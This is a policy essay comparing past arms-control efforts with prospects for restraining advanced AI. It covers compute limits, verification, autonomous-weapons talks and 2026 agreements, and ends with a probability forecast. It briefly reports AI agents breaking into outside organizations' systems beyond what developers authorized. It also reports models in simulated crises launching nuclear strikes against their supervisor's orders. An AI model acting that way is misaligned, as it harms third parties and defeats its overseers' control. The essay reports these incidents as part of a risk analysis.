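A clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden seems to help but not to be enough. Every success had one, at least for the act that mattered most, but so did four of the seven failures, including the submarine ban and the Baruch Plan.

The remaining features do not distinguish the successes from the failures. Agreement was easier in several cases because few parties were involved, but fission secrecy and the Baruch Plan failed even though few parties had to agree. Several limits held without inspectors, while navies broke the later submarine rules even though their enemies could see the violations. Campaigners were active in both successes and failures, and as with lasers, they influenced the timing more clearly than the outcome.

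### Too few cases for so many explanations

Six features with only two possible values each would allow 64 combinations, but the table contains sixteen cases, so almost any result could fit several explanations.

Even the strongest pattern, that all five cases of high military value were failures, is less certain than it looks. If military value had no connection with the outcome, this would happen by chance about once in 200 tries, because only 21 of the 4,368 ways to choose five cases from the sixteen contain only failures. But the cases are not independent. If the three Hague limits count as one case and the two nuclear attempts as another, two high-value cases remain among four failures and nine successes. The probability that both would be failures by chance is then 6 in 78, or about one in 13. Someone who already knows the outcomes may also rate a weapon as valuable because states refused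 to give it up.

The simplest sceptical explanation is that low military value accounts for nearly all the successes, and that clear rules, campaigns and inspections mattered little. The record mostly supports this for decisions to give up a weapon entirely. None of the attempts in the table persuaded states to renounce a weapon they expected to be decisive.

Long-range nuclear missiles are the main difficulty for this account. They were among the most valuable weapons either superpower had, far more valuable than anti-satellite weapons, yet the superpowers limited the missiles by treaty and not the anti-satellite weapons. The missiles' value did not fall between 1964 and 1972, but by 1972 each side could count the other's missiles without sending inspectors, and the two arsenals had become more equal.

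Those treaties limited how many missiles each country had and let both keep thousands of warheads. States seem to abandon a weapon only when they think little of it, but they can agree to limit one they value highly if they can see what the other side has. The limits on missiles lasted only as long as both governments wanted them.

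## What the record implies for AI

Advanced AI is a hard case for restraint, judging by the features that separated past successes from failures. Governments expect it to give their armed forces a large advantage, companies expect to make a lot of money from it, and people already use it throughout the civilian economy. None of the sixteen attempts compared above clearly involved a technology with all three features.

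Military interest in AI has gone well beyond research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes contractors building software that assigns tasks to drones and suggests targets to soldiers. The US military also plans to use AI to analyse battlefield information for commanders, in a command network meant to include nuclear forces.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are both numerous and hard to tell apart. A military AI system may look like a civilian one, with the only clues to its purpose in its code. Inspectors would need access to its inner workings, and that access could expose other weapons and products that rely on similar software. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". This is a prediction from their theory, since AI was not among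 the 24 technologies they studied.

One proposal is that states limit their observable actions instead of their capabilities. Restraint on destroying satellites worked this way. The acknowledged drawback is that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. States can tolerate this delay when the damage is one lost satellite, but not when it is a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

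### Narrower targets

One argument for comparing AI with the more hopeful cases is that few organizations can build the most capable systems. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, train them on specialized chips in enormous data centres. In this respect, frontier AI looks more like CFC production, where governments had only a few firms to regulate, than like ordinary software. An agreement could therefore be limited to the largest training runs, the long computations in which a new model learns from data.

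A limit on the size of training runs would also spare inspectors from having to separate military projects from civilian ones, a problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, because it would apply whatever the model was for. The comprehensive test ban takes the same approach by forbidding nuclear explosions for any purpose. Countries would give up much more under the AI limit, because they would lose civilian benefits too.

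Daley examines a milder bargain, in which the United States and China could both keep training models but would declare every training run above an agreed size and let a joint body monitor it. Data centres and their power supplies are easy to see, and chips might one day produce cryptographic records of how they were used. But a monitor checking the size of a run could also learn how quickly a country can bring chips into use, which buildings are used for national security work, and how a company trains its models.

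Daley thinks these problems would make one another worse. A government that fears spying will hand over less data, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying. The rival's domestic critics then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI can strengthen this cycle because it extracts more secrets from the same data. He wants monitoring systems that confirm compliance and reveal almost nothing else. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this extra information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a hostile state.

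*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* is more pessimistic about verification. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a legal one that looked the same by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The paper argues that nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty requiring models to be safe. It is a weaker objection to a treaty limiting training runs, because measuring how much computation a data centre performed is much more like counting neutrons than predicting how a model will behave.

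The size of a training run is only a proxy for danger, however, and it will become a worse one. Better training methods will let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. Models can also gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. And because developers can copy a finished model, inspectors who discover a violation after training may be too late to contain it. A limit on training runs could delay dangerous models, but probably not indefinitely.

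Autonomous weapons are another narrow target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) describes them as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Some work without AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a person still chooses their targets. The definition is fairly clear, but it is hard to check whether a weapon meets it, since a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks. Armies also want these weapons much more than they wanted blinding lasers.

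### Four analogues from RAND

RAND, an American research organization, chose its reference class differently. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four technologies that people had already proposed as models for governing it. The first four columns below are his ratings, and the last summarizes his account of what happened.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Military and civilian uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical assets to control | Outcome |
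|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slower spread than feared; large arsenals remain |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Decreasingly | Yes | Mostly successful private governance |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | Controls largely failed |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | The 1974 pause held; limits on embryo editing did not |

Encryption is the least familiar of these cases and may be the most useful warning. In the 1970s, academics invented methods that let anyone communicate secretly. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding for such research and then to restrict its spread. The government treated strong encryption as a munition and limited its export. But banks, hospitals and online shops came to need it, and American companies lost business to foreign competitors. A National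 Academies report criticized the controls in 1996, and the government removed most of them within a few years.

The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still got it. The controls also encouraged companies to build deliberately weak encryption into their products, which left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer therefore warns against relying on control of software or model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned.

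His conclusions depend on how AI develops. If dangerous systems remain expensive and need specialized chips, he thinks governments could borrow from nuclear controls, perhaps by creating an inspection agency. If people can eventually build them on ordinary computers, such controls will not work, and governments will have to rely more on shared norms among researchers. He also thinks a moratorium is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on the risks. He cites a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, which even many of its signatories ignored.

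Vermeer chose his cases because influential people were already citing them, so his study can't show how often governance works. It is more useful for identifying which facts about AI would make one precedent a better guide than another. Of these facts, AI's need for scarce chips is the most important to the case for optimism.

### Is AI still before harm?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. Both companies acknowledged that their systems were involved. These break-ins are demonstrated harm because investigators have traced them to particular AI systems.

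An agreement against such break-ins would no longer be pre-emptive, but an agreement against an AI-assisted pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI still could be. The break-ins make a loss of control easier to imagine, because AI agents did things their developers had not authorized. But the developers were able to investigate and contain the break-ins, and people who fear a catastrophe think this might become impossible with more capable systems.

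The first harm from autonomous weapons is harder to date. Activists say armies have already used drones in a few cases to attack targets without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a strike, so the first injury may have happened without proof. The suspected laser injuries in the Iran–Iraq war are similarly hard to prove. A ban signed now would probably come after the first harm but before widespread use.

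Other evidence warns of possible harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* reports experiments in which language models played military or political leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. A later study of twelve newer models found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These results are a reason to keep such models away from real weapons, although a model may act differently outside a simulation.

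If AI follows the pattern of the ozone layer and nuclear testing, governments will act after some limited harm but before the worst. The events of 2026 partly test this, since Vermeer had suggested that a shocking incident might create the consensus needed for a moratorium. The break-ins were serious but killed nobody, and the agreements reached in the following months were weak.

### The autonomous weapons talks

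Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which they added the ban on blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Convention's review conference, in Geneva that November, start negotiating binding rules.

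About 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal for such rules was weakened over a week of talks. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told one another in the corridors. Early in the week, most states backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. On Friday the protocol became a "framework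 protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. By about two on Saturday morning it was an "instrument" of unspecified legal force, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

The final decision gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

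Nakamitsu is right that the decision allows the talks to continue. The same Convention banned blinding lasers only months after the United States had opposed a ban, but the Pentagon could give up those weapons without losing much. The United States and Russia are now among the leading developers of AI weapons and want fewer limits on building them. The supporters could leave the Convention and write their own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did. That would probably restrain the countries that joined, but not the ones whose weapons worry campaigners most.

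### What the other agreements require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Unlike the rules that grew out of Asilomar, it has no funder that can withhold money from companies that ignore it.

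The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on advanced AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected a first meeting by November. That month US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had established the dialogue and were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The governments also expected to share methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

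Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of China's state news agency, which quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control. No written statement from the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Two days after the meeting, the talks in Geneva ended without binding rules.

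| Step in 2026 | Who took it | What it binds them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies | Nothing; it asks the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research |
| White House accord, September | Six companies and President Trump | Nothing in law; the companies promise internal controls and outside audits |
| US–China dialogue, September | Two governments | To talk and to set up a channel for reporting incidents |
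| Shenzhen understanding, November | Two leaders | Nothing in writing |
| Geneva decision, November | Parties to the Convention | To work on an instrument for two years |

None of these steps limits what anyone may build. The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to the limits on behaviour that Vaynman and Volpe recommend, but such limits depend on others being able to see violations, as every major power can when someone destroys a satellite. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a person approved a strike. The two leaders also left "major" undefined, at least in public.

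The dialogue may still be useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that AI arms control may be premature, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and that confidence-building measures could come first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments should figure out now how AI errors could start or worsen a war. If they don't, he expects deadly mistakes to continue until a catastrophe forces everyone to reconsider.

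### Hopeful and sceptical readings

Maas draws hope from the number of forgotten cases in which states held back, particularly the two dozen or so nuclear weapons programmes that governments abandoned. He is right that this history contradicts the idea that every country builds whatever it can. It gives less reason for hope about AI, because the countries that abandoned these programmes were mostly middle powers, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept building. Restraint by Sweden or Brazil would not prevent an AI catastrophe that began in an American or Chinese laboratory, but it could limit the number of countries that must agree.

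AI Impacts offers evidence that people sometimes refuse a technology even when it is very valuable. Regulators, scientists and protesters held back geoengineering, nuclear power and some vaccine trials without any treaty. A regulator with the power to stop the release of an AI model could have a similar effect within one country. But AI companies have a stronger incentive to go ahead, because they keep much of what they earn, while no single country had much to gain from going first with geoengineering. Germany could also close its nuclear plants regardless of what France did, but an American government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power will care very much what China does.

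Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is optimistic that AI can be restrained through its hardware. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that nobody has to build AI that surpasses people across the board. He proposes legal limits on the computation used to train and run models, and compares AI chips with enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and possible to count. The comparison is good for now, but unlike uranium, the same chips can do steadily more as developers find better methods. His limits would therefore have to tighten over time, and governments would have to renegotiate them against growing commercial pressure.

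Suleyman's scepticism about restraint is better supported by his argument from incentives than by his argument from history, which relies on technologies that became famous because they spread. AI combines rivalry, profit and open research more than almost any earlier technology that people tried to restrain.

Scharre and Lamberth regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and think states are very unlikely to ban its military use altogether. They are more hopeful about limits on particular uses. The record supports this view, since the bans that held were mostly narrow. But a ban on certain weapons would do nothing about a civilian model that helps someone design a virus or that escapes its developer's control. The limits governments could most easily accept may therefore miss the most dangerous systems.

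### A worked forecast

For an agreement to prevent a catastrophe, governments must reach it in time, it must cover the dangerous activity, and they must keep it. The chance that all three happen is:

P(reached in time) × P(covers the danger, if reached) × P(kept, if reached and relevant)

History provides numbers mainly for the last term, the chance that governments keep an agreement. Twelve of the thirteen pre-emptive attempts counted earlier produced some kind of limit, but the list omits most of the proposals that went nowhere, so that rate cannot be used as the chance that AI talks will succeed. The table below uses invented values of 0.3 for reaching an agreement in time and 0.5 for the agreement covering the danger. It estimates the last term from past limits, with the same correction for small numbers as before.

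| Past limits treated as similar to AI | Held | Chance of being kept | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 9 of 12 | 0.73 | 11% |
| Explicit bans on a weapon or its use, without the empty places | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 7.5% |
| Bombing from the air, gas and anti-satellite weapons | 1 of 4 | 0.30 | 4.5% |
| Bombing from the air only | 0 of 2 | 0.17 | 2.5% |

The estimate falls by a factor of more than four as the reference class gets closer to AI. The two guessed probabilities matter even more. An optimist might put the chance of a timely agreement at 0.6 and the chance that it covers the danger at 0.7. With the most favourable reference class, these give 31%. A pessimist who chose 0.1 and 0.3, with the least favourable class, would get 0.5%. The optimist's estimate is about 60 times the pessimist's. The choice of reference class accounts for a factor of about four, and the two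 guesses account for a factor of 14. Most of this disagreement therefore comes from the guesses, for which the historical record offers few numbers.

The three terms also affect one another, so changing one to improve the forecast changes the others too. In Geneva, delegates made agreement easier by removing the prohibitions, but this also made the result less likely to cover anything dangerous. A strict cap on training runs would cover more of the danger, but governments would be less likely to accept it and more tempted to cheat.

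The result also depends heavily on how long an agreement must hold. Suppose it has to last only five years while researchers make AI safer. All twelve past limits, including those that later failed, were still holding after five years, so the chance of being kept rises to 0.96. With the original guesses for the other two terms, the result is 14%. But the rules on gas and bombing had lasted that long mainly because the European great powers had not yet fought one another. AI companies compete every day, so a limit on AI would face a serious test much sooner.

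### Do states always race?

States do not always race to develop dangerous weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons, and states have abandoned many nuclear programmes. A more careful claim is that states race for weapons they expect to be decisive. This fits the sixteen cases compared earlier, in which all five attempts to restrain something of high military value failed. But five failures cannot establish that such attempts always fail. If each attempt had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about once in 20 tries. The five cases are also related, so they are weaker evidence than five independent failures would be.

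The claim that states do not give up decisive weapons can become impossible to disprove, because a sceptic can say that any weapon a government gave up was not decisive after all. To avoid this, the sceptic has to judge a weapon's value before learning whether it was given up. Long-range nuclear missiles were recognised as decisive before the United States and the Soviet Union limited them in 1972. But each country kept enough of them to destroy the other, so a sceptic can call the limits a managed race and an optimist can call them coordination. For AI, it matters whether a managed race would be enough, because a cap that left rival countries with very capable systems might prevent a surprise attack but not an accident.

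The missile limits also depended on rough equality between the two sides, which may not exist in AI. Daley points out that if a small lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to accept even monitoring. If neither side expects a lead to last, both could gain from a warning of what the other is doing. Nobody knows whether a lead would last, and governments will act on what they believe. A government that is sure its rival will race has no reason to find out whether the rival would accept a limit. But trusting a rival can also backfire, as the United States found when the Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961.
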